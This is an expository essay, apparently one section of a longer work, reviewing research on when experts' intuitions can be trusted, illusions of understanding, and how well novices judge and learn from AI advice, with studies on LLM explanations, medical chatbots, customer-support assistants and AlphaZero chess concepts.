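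An expert's saying "I can't explain it" is weak evidence that nobody can. A patient interviewer may help the expert identify the cue they rely on, or an analyst may find it by comparing cases.

### When to trust an expert who can't explain

Birdwatchers call the overall look that lets them name a bird from a brief glimpse its "jizz". They generally consider such identifications reliable but want some objective confirmation. Horsey tells of a crowd that gathered to see a distant wading bird whose look none of them recognised. When it landed nearby, it turned out to be a very common species that had lost its tail.

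In 2009 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein tried to work out when people should trust intuition. Kahneman had studied errors of judgement, and Klein had studied fire commanders, who often recognised what kind of fire they were facing and acted on the first plan that seemed workable. They had expected to disagree but agreed on two conditions for trusting intuition. The environment must be regular enough for cues to predict what will happen, and the person must have had the chance to learn those cues through long practice with prompt, clear feedback.

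A regular environment can still involve luck. A poker player never knows the next card, but the odds are stable and the player can learn them. Predicting political events decades ahead offers neither stable odds nor a good chance to learn them, because the cues are poor and the forecaster may retire before finding out what happened.

Chick sexing meets both conditions, because the bead differs between the sexes and hatcheries keep records of mistakes. Reading X-rays is a mixed case, since tumours leave fairly regular signs but a radiologist who misses one may never find out.

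Kahneman and Klein also warned that an expert's confidence is a poor guide, because people can feel just as sure in fields where nobody predicts well. A record of results is a better guide, and Larrick and Feiler make it part of their definition of expertise, which requires superior and reproducible performance. A novice who can't follow an expert's reasoning can still ask how often and how soon the expert learns the right answer, and how often the expert was right. But that record only covers the kind of case it came from. The birdwatchers, for example, had presumably seen very few birds without tails.

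### The illusion of explanatory depth

Listeners also misjudge how much they have understood. In 2002 Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil published experiments on the "illusion of explanatory depth", people's tendency to think they can explain how things work in more detail than they can.

*Understanding, fast and shallow* (Gaviria and Corredor, 2024) describes a procedure in which participants first learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. They used it to rate how well they understood 48 things, such as zippers and can openers. Then they wrote step-by-step explanations of how four of these things worked, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation and rated themselves again.

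People rated their understanding lower after trying to explain. The average drop was about half a standard deviation, according to a later estimate based on two of the original studies. People overestimated their understanding more for mechanisms than for facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta. Someone trying to name the capital of Peru either remembers it or doesn't, but a lifelong zipper user can picture the teeth and the slider, and may only notice a gap in their understanding when they have to say what the slider does to the teeth.

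One explanation, from *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing*, is that people confuse knowing how to use a device with knowing how its parts produce the result. People may also think they know what they could easily look up. The essay *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* predicts that the illusion of understanding will grow as search engines and AI make answers easier to get. Gaviria and Corredor suspected that people overrate their knowledge of subjects they feel they ought to know. Their earlier studies supported this, but a new experiment with 255 students did not.

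Education doesn't remove the illusion. Gaviria and Corredor cite a study by Matthew Fisher and Frank Keil in which graduates overestimated how well they could explain topics from their own degree subject, but not everyday topics. Graduates may remember that they once understood something without noticing how much they have forgotten.

Trying to explain one thing can lower people's ratings of how well they understand other things too. In *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, Meyers, Gretton and colleagues (2023) tested the usual interpretation, that a person who tries to explain a zipper discovers what they don't know about zippers. They asked people to rate their understanding of six things, explain one of them and then rate all six again. In the first experiment, with 240 people, ratings fell for the devices people hadn't explained as well as for the one they had. In the third, explaining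 a mechanical device could lower people's ratings of how well they understood even an unrelated subject, such as snow.

In their second and third experiments, Meyers and colleagues also asked some people to copy out a description of a room instead of explaining something. These people's ratings fell too, in the second experiment by about half as much as the ratings of people who gave explanations. Some of the drop in studies without such a comparison may therefore come from asking the same question twice. Explaining still lowered ratings more than copying did. But in the second experiment, the difference between copying and explaining the device they had rated was only just significant (p = .046), and only on a one-sided test.

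The illusion has replicated well, but it is less certain why people lower their ratings of their own understanding after trying to explain something. Failing to explain one thing may make them more modest about everything for a while. If so, a listener who lowers their rating now judges their understanding more accurately but may still not know which part they misunderstood.

### Watching someone else do it

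Watching a demonstration can make people more confident in their ability without improving it. Kardas and O'Brien (2018), in *Easier Seen Than Done*, tested this in six experiments with 2,225 people. In the first, people watched a video of a man pulling a tablecloth from under a set of dishes, either once or 20 times, then rated their chance of doing it on a scale from 1 to 7. The average rating was 3.1 among those who watched once and 3.9 among those who watched 20 times.

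Other people read instructions for the trick. They rated their confidence about the same whether they had five seconds to read or a minute (3.0 and 3.1), and both groups were more confident than people who had only thought about the trick (2.5). Repetition seems to inflate confidence more when people watch than when they read.

Three further experiments compared confidence with performance. In the darts experiment, some people made the predictions and others threw the darts. In the other two, each person made a prediction and then had one attempt.

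| Average score | Predicted, after one viewing | Predicted, after 20 viewings | Actual, after one viewing | Actual, after 20 viewings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One dart (0–100 points) | 34 | 44 | 27 | 21 |
| Moonwalk (rated 1–10) | 3.2 | 4.5 | 3.6 | 3.3 |
| Tracing game (0–100%) | 56 | 68 | 48 | 49 |

People who watched more times predicted that they would do better in every case, but their performance did not differ significantly. For darts and the moonwalk, the predictions of people who watched only once did not differ reliably from how they did. Most of the moonwalkers who had watched 20 times said afterwards that they had done worse than they expected.

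Kardas and O'Brien traced the effect to seeing what the performer does. When they cropped the tablecloth video to show only the table, people who watched it 20 times no longer felt they had learned significantly more than people who watched it once. They could still see the trick succeed, but they couldn't follow the man's hands.

The videos were short and showed physical skills, and each person had only one attempt. Repeated watching might still help people learn faster once they start practising. The results also may not apply to lessons that point out common mistakes, because a clip of a perfect throw doesn't show any.

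A video can make people more confident even when it teaches them nothing. In a New Zealand study described in Scimex's *It might not take much for people to get overly confident*, researchers showed some of 780 participants a video of a pilot landing a plane. A retired airline pilot called the video "100% useless" for training, but people who had watched it were more confident that they could land a plane in an emergency. *Semantic context produces overconfidence in one’s ability to perform highly specialised skills* extends this research to 11 experiments with 3,529 people. The studies measured confidence and did not test whether participants could land a plane.

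### Explaining, performing and predicting

In their last experiment, Kardas and O'Brien tried to correct the illusion. They asked 150 museum visitors to watch a juggler 20 times and rate how much they had learned. Some visitors then spent a minute writing a detailed explanation of how the juggler did it, others read the size and weight of the pins, and others held the pins without juggling them. Holding the pins lowered the average rating from 3.1 to 2.2 on a seven-point scale. The other two groups hardly changed their ratings.

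This is compatible with the zipper experiments, in which writing an explanation did lower people's ratings. A viewer can describe a juggler's throws and catches quite accurately without being able to juggle, so writing the description doesn't reveal any ignorance. Holding three heavy pins gives the viewer some idea of how hard juggling would be. People have to explain a mechanism to find the link they are missing, but to find out whether they have a skill, they have to try it or at least come close.

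Someone who has just read a physicist's solution to the spring problem could test their understanding by explaining why the height of the fall appears in the equation, or by predicting what would happen if the block started higher. A prediction can be marked, and a wrong one points to a particular misunderstanding, whereas a self-rating can fall simply because the person has become more modest. This suggestion goes beyond the research, since none of these experiments tested people who had to judge an expert's solution.

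Watching a skill can also change how people judge others who try it. In experiments from a conference poster by Wald (2020), people who had watched a successful performance 20 times were more critical of someone's failed attempt than people who had watched it once. They were also more critical when they knew that the person who failed had watched it 20 times, as if that should have been enough to learn the skill. Judges who tried the skill themselves became less critical.

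## What novices gain when an AI advises them

Suppose a student gives an AI model a mechanics problem. A 0.01 kg bullet flies at 300 metres per second into a 1.99 kg block of wood that hangs from long strings, and lodges in the block. How high does the block swing?

The model replies fluently that energy is conserved, so the bullet's kinetic energy becomes the potential energy of the block with the bullet inside it. If m is the mass of the bullet, v its speed, M the mass of the block and h the height it reaches, then

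½mv² = (m + M)gh.

The bullet has 450 joules of kinetic energy, and the block and bullet together have a mass of 2 kg, so h is about 23 metres.

In fact the block rises about 11 cm. The bullet tears and heats the wood as it slows down, and this takes nearly all of its kinetic energy. The momentum stays the same, because nothing else pushes the block and bullet sideways during the impact. If V is their shared speed just afterwards,

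mv = (m + M)V,

so V is 1.5 metres per second. The block loses almost no energy after that, so the solver can now set ½(m + M)V² equal to (m + M)gh. This gives h = V²/2g, or about 0.11 metres. Only 2.25 of the original 450 joules went into the swing.

A novice can check a lot of the wrong solution and find that the algebra and arithmetic are correct and the units work out to metres. But the result looks suspicious, since 23 metres is about the height of a seven-storey building, and few people would expect a bullet to throw a block of wood that high. A novice who pictures this will reject the answer but still won't know which step is wrong.

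But that check works only because the numbers are extreme. If a 10-gram dart hits a 90-gram piece of hanging foam at 10 metres per second and sticks, the same mistake gives a rise of 51 cm, while the correct method gives 5 cm. Both heights sound reasonable to someone who has never tried it.

Asking how the answer changes with the numbers would have exposed the student's mistake in the spring problem, where the height of the fall was missing from the equation. It doesn't help much here:

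| Method | Height of the swing |
|---|---|
| Energy conserved throughout (wrong) | [m/(m + M)] × v²/2g |
| Momentum first, then energy (right) | [m/(m + M)]² × v²/2g |

In both formulas, a faster bullet sends the block higher and a heavier block rises less. The formulas also agree when the block has no mass. They differ only by the square, which a novice has no reason to expect.

A physicist reads "lodges in the block" and infers that the impact dissipates energy. As in the putty problem, the text doesn't state this, so a scaffold's menus wouldn't reveal it. Someone who knows could explain it in one sentence: the wood ends up torn and hot, and the energy for that must have come from the bullet. A novice can understand this and check it against everyday experience. But a model that has missed the energy loss is unlikely to include it in its explanation.

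### Explanations of wrong answers

The student has a fluent answer and no expert to ask. Sandwiching experiments imitate this situation. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested how different explanations affect people who can't verify an AI's answer. Some participants saw the model's reasoning trace, the working it writes out before answering. Others saw either a summary of the trace, an explanation written after the answer, or arguments for and against the answer.

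Reasoning traces and after-the-fact explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer, whether it was right or wrong. Only arguments for and against the answer made people better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. In the bullet problem, an argument against the answer might be that the wood heats up. The novice would then have to decide whether heating matters, which is much easier than thinking of heating in the first place.

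*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports a more encouraging result. The experiment used questions from the LSAT, the entrance exam for American law schools. People saw the AI's answer with one of four kinds of support.

| What people saw | Agreed with correct AI answers | Recovered from wrong AI answers |
|---|---|---|
| The answer alone | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| The answer and its estimated probability | 55.0% | 35.0% |
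| The answer and an expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% |
| The answer and a language model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% |

The language model's explanations persuaded people and also helped them recover when the AI was wrong. Even so, people failed to correct more than half of the AI's mistakes. The experts' explanations helped less, perhaps because experts leave things out. Consistent with this, participants rated the language model's explanations most favourably.

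The two experiments may have had different results because people could check the explanations in only one of them. An LSAT question contains most of the information needed to answer it, so a reader can compare each step of an explanation with the text. Palod and colleagues simulated a situation without such checks. The studies differ in other ways too, but an overseer who can't follow the subject is closer to the situation Palod and colleagues simulated.

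Better judgement also doesn't guarantee a better result. If the LSAT percentages stayed the same whatever the AI's accuracy, people who saw the language model's explanations would outscore the AI only if it was right less than about 81% of the time. Above that, they would do better to accept every answer, because overruling the AI would lose them more correct answers than it gained. For people who saw only the AI's answer, the threshold is about 42%.

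This calculation treats all mistakes as equally bad, but an overseer may care most about a few dangerous ones. People would probably also trust a better AI more, so the percentages would change. Still, a novice who rejects an excellent adviser's answers on weak grounds will usually make things worse.

Similar cases can also help people judge an answer. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes two earlier experiments in which non-experts used simple classifiers, much weaker than current language models, to predict people's income brackets from census data and occupations from short biographies. Examples similar to the case at hand were the only kind of explanation that improved people's overall performance. On the income task, people who saw highlights of the details that had influenced the AI's prediction did worse than the control group.

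An example gives a novice something to compare the new case with, as the labelled ECGs did. A highlight only shows where to look, so the novice still has to know what is normal.

Evidence from outside the AI can also help. In a fact-checking experiment reported in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), the evidence behind an AI's answer mattered most to participants, whether or not they also saw an explanation. They found the explanations useful mainly as signs of where the AI might be less reliable. They also gave much more attention to sources when the evidence appeared beside the answer than people usually do when there is only a link.

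Without evidence, people may judge an answer by whether it is consistent. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) cites research in which people noticed when a language model's responses were inconsistent, but were less sensitive to whether they were correct. The wrong solution to the bullet problem is consistent because it applies one principle from start to finish. A reader might even prefer it to the correct solution, which changes principles halfway through.

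All these experiments measured how people used advice while they could see it, so they are evidence about borrowing. The LSAT and false-trust studies appeared in April and May 2026, before the strongest models now available. A newer model makes fewer mistakes and, if asked, can write a better case against its own answer, but its remaining mistakes may be harder for a novice to notice.

### What people tell the model

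In these experiments, the researchers chose the question. People who ask for advice in everyday life have to describe the problem themselves, and their description depends on how they represent it.

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 adults in the UK written medical scenarios to treat as their own. One was about a 20-year-old student who suddenly gets a terrible headache on a night out. Participants had to name the conditions they were considering and choose what to do, on a five-point scale from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance. Three doctors had agreed on the right course of action for each of the ten scenarios, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

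Bean and colleagues randomly assigned people to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group whose members could use whatever they normally would at home, such as a search engine. The experiment ran from August to October 2024.

| Share of cases with at least one relevant condition | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, given the whole scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
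| Model, in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant's final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the participants who used the models. The groups did not differ significantly in choosing what to do, and people chose correctly about 43% of the time overall. So those who used the models gained very little from them, even though the models could do much better alone.

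Part of the loss happened before the model gave any advice. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16 of them, the participant's first message contained only some of the information the model needed. Seven of those participants mentioned more symptoms later, either because the model asked or without prompting.

People may have left out facts because they didn't know the facts mattered. In a sample message in the paper's diagram of the experiment, the person writes only that their head really hurts. A doctor would want to know how quickly the pain began, because a sudden, severe headache can be a sign of bleeding around the brain. Someone without an illness script for that condition may see "suddenly" as part of the story rather than a symptom. Bean and colleagues note that doctors interview patients partly because patients may not know which symptoms are important.

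However, the experiment can't show why people left information out. Participants had the whole scenario in writing, along with irrelevant details about the person's life, and some may just have been typing as little as possible. Researchers could test this better by asking participants afterwards which facts they thought were important, or by having some of them copy in the full text.

The models also made mistakes. Two people described symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, but one was correctly told to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room. In two other conversations, the model gave a correct answer, then added wrong ones after the participant gave more details.

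Participants often left out relevant conditions that had come up in their conversations with the model. At least about two-thirds of the conversations mentioned a relevant condition, but barely a third of the final answers did. On average, the models suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Participants listed 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct, so they were hardly better than chance at picking out the correct suggestions.

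To choose between two possible diagnoses, a person needs to know what would distinguish them. One participant seems to have managed without this knowledge by holding back a symptom and using it to test the model's suggestions. Another trusted the model because it "seemed pretty confident".

Knowing medicine doesn't guarantee good use of a model either. Bean and colleagues cite a study in which doctors using a language model were only marginally better at diagnosis than doctors without one, and both did worse than the model alone. Experts have to decide when to give up their first impression, which may be as hard for them as choosing between suggestions is for a novice.

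The 2024 models are now old, and a newer one could close some of these gaps. The right follow-up questions, like those a doctor asks, could bring out facts that the patient didn't think to mention. Clearer answers could identify the most likely condition and what to do about it. Bean and colleagues expected newer models to score higher on medical tests but were unsure whether people using them would do better.

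The researchers had good reason to be cautious, because when they replaced the human participants with ones simulated by a language model, the simulated participants named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than the real people did. The simulated results also did not show which scenarios real people would find hard. Adam Mahdi, the paper's senior author, told the University of Oxford (2026) that AI systems need testing with diverse, real users, just as new medicines need clinical trials.

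The experiment is evidence that borrowing failed, but it provides little evidence about acquiring because it didn't test whether anyone had learned to recognise the conditions afterwards.

### Questions on a screen and work at a bench

Novices can struggle to use advice in other kinds of work too. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. People with access to mid-2025 language models were not significantly more likely to complete a core set of tasks than those with only the internet. Very few people in either group completed the set, so the trial could have missed a modest benefit.

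By contrast, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* found that access to language models substantially helped novices with biology problems on a computer. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different tasks and people, but the difference fits Collins's point that written instructions can leave out part of a practical skill. A novice working on a computer can also submit the model's answer directly, whereas a novice at a bench has to carry it out.

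Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* reports that the laboratory result surprised many experts, who had predicted a larger effect. It describes the trial as a "snapshot" of mid-2025 and a baseline for later trials. Models have since improved and people have had more practice with them, so the result shouldn't reassure anyone about current models without a new trial.

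### When the assistant breaks down

The best evidence on whether people keep what they borrow from an AI comes from a workplace study. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) covers 5,172 customer-support agents who answered small businesses' questions about accounting and payroll software. About a third of them received an AI assistant, mostly in late 2020 and early 2021. The assistant was built on GPT-3, a model from 2020, and suggested replies and links to technical documents, which the agents could use, edit or ignore.

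Support work involves diagnosis. A customer who types "I can't log in" might have forgotten the password, been locked out of the account or left caps lock on. The best agents often ask more questions before deciding on a cause, which takes longer at first but avoids solving the wrong problem. The assistant's developer trained it on past conversations and marked which ones came from top agents. A new agent could therefore send a good question it suggested without knowing why a top agent would ask it.

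With the assistant, agents resolved 15% more problems per hour on average. The gain was about 30% for less skilled and less experienced agents, and assisted agents with two months' experience did as well as unassisted agents with more than six. The most skilled agents gained little, and the quality of their conversations fell slightly. Managers decided who got the assistant and when, so this was not a randomised experiment, though results from a small randomised pilot were similar.

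Some of the gain came from better writing. Most of the agents worked in the Philippines, and their English became more fluent and sounded more idiomatic to American customers. But the assistant also seems to have supplied knowledge. Among problems that were equally common overall, it shortened conversations by about 15% for those an agent had seen least often and about 10% for those the agent had seen most often. If the assistant had only helped people write faster, it should have helped about equally with both kinds of problem.

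The system occasionally broke down for a few minutes or hours, which let Brynjolfsson and colleagues see how agents worked without it. During these outages, agents still worked faster than they had before getting the assistant. The improvement grew with time, from little after one month with the assistant to a clear gain after three.

Agents who had followed the suggestions closely from the start improved quickly, even when the AI was down, while those who had often ignored them did not. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that agents learned by trying a suggestion and seeing how the customer reacted. Support work suits this kind of learning because customers reply within minutes and the same problems come up again. Kahneman and Klein gave much the same conditions for trusting an expert's intuition.

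This is fairly good evidence that some agents acquired a skill, but breakdowns were rare and may not have happened at typical times, so the estimates are imprecise. The agents who followed suggestions may also have been keener to learn. During breakdowns, Brynjolfsson and colleagues could measure only how long a conversation lasted, not whether the agent solved the problem, so the agents could have learned to move a conversation along without getting better at diagnosis.

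*Generative AI in Action* (2026), a later field experiment in customer service at the Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba, found that AI assistance improved the interaction between agents and customers but not how well customers' problems were resolved. The assistance also disrupted the work of the best agents. The American support conversations were longer and more complicated than Alibaba's, so the assistant there may have had more diagnostic knowledge to pass on.

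GPT-3 is now six years old, and a current model could answer far more of the questions correctly, so novices would probably gain more while it was running. They might keep less, because an agent who can paste in a complete answer has little reason to think about how it works. The breakdowns in 2020 and 2021 don't show whether novices would keep less, because the assistant made no suggestion for many messages even when it was working, and agents had to answer those themselves.

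### Grandmasters who studied AlphaZero

The support agents mostly learned things that other people already knew. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025; preprint 2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tried to teach people chess ideas that human players may never have had. The ideas came from AlphaZero, a program described in a 2018 paper, which reached superhuman strength at chess by playing against itself, without learning from human games. It can't explain its moves in words.

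Schut and colleagues looked for ideas inside the program's neural network, which represents each chess position as a long list of numbers. They compared the line of play that AlphaZero preferred with a worse line it had considered. If z⁺ is the list of numbers at one step of the better line and z⁻ is the list at the same step of the worse one, they looked for a set of weights v such that

v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

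at every step. The dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding the results, so v gives the better line a score at least as high as the worse one throughout. Many sets of weights would do this, and they chose the one with the smallest total size, which makes most of the weights zero. They called the result a concept, and then searched for other positions where the same weights favoured AlphaZero's choice.

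Schut and colleagues kept a concept for teaching only if an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero could learn it from examples. This test eliminated 97.6% of these concepts. They also dropped concepts that human games represented just as well as AlphaZero's games did.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to solve puzzles based on the concepts that remained. Next they saw AlphaZero's solutions, and finally they tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. They never saw the concepts named or described.

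| Grandmaster | Solved before studying the solutions | Solved afterwards, new puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, the grandmasters went from 25% correct to 47%. They could not see AlphaZero's solutions during the final test, so they had learned something, at least for a short time. There was no later test to see whether it lasted.

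It is less clear what the grandmasters learned, because there was no control group of grandmasters. When Schut and colleagues taught the weaker version of AlphaZero, examples of a concept worked better than random positions from AlphaZero's games, but they didn't make this comparison with people. Studying any set of surprising solutions might have led a grandmaster to look for surprising moves in general. Schut and colleagues mention this possibility, but think top players are less susceptible to it because they already look for unusual ideas.

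Performance improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. The reported standard error of 0.12 looks too small, because the usual formula gives at least 0.3 for any set of eight gains, three ties and two losses with this average. The gain would probably still be statistically significant, but with much less certainty. Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept.

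One puzzle shows how much the grandmasters already had to know. White could move a bishop straight to e3, a natural developing move and the one the grandmaster chose. AlphaZero moved the bishop to g5 first. If Black pushes a pawn to h6 to chase it away, the bishop retreats to e3. The pawn on h6 weakens the defences around Black's king, so the detour helps White even though it seems to waste a move. A few moves later, White can give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still have the better position, but the same sacrifice would lose if the pawn were not on h6.

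A beginner could memorise the bishop's detour and repeat it in that position. To use the idea elsewhere, they would have to recognise when a small weakness near the king is worth more than a queen. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of four puzzles at first, then two of four after seeing only a few examples. But grandmasters already know the patterns needed to understand those examples, so this improvement doesn't show that a novice could learn the same way.

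Schut and colleagues chose grandmasters because they suspected that only players at the frontier of chess could learn these ideas, and they say other players may need a different kind of teaching. The grandmasters couldn't ask why their own moves were worse. Schut and colleagues suggest letting future learners play out their own ideas against AlphaZero to see how it responds. A current language model might also be able to describe AlphaZero's plans in words or answer a player's questions about them.
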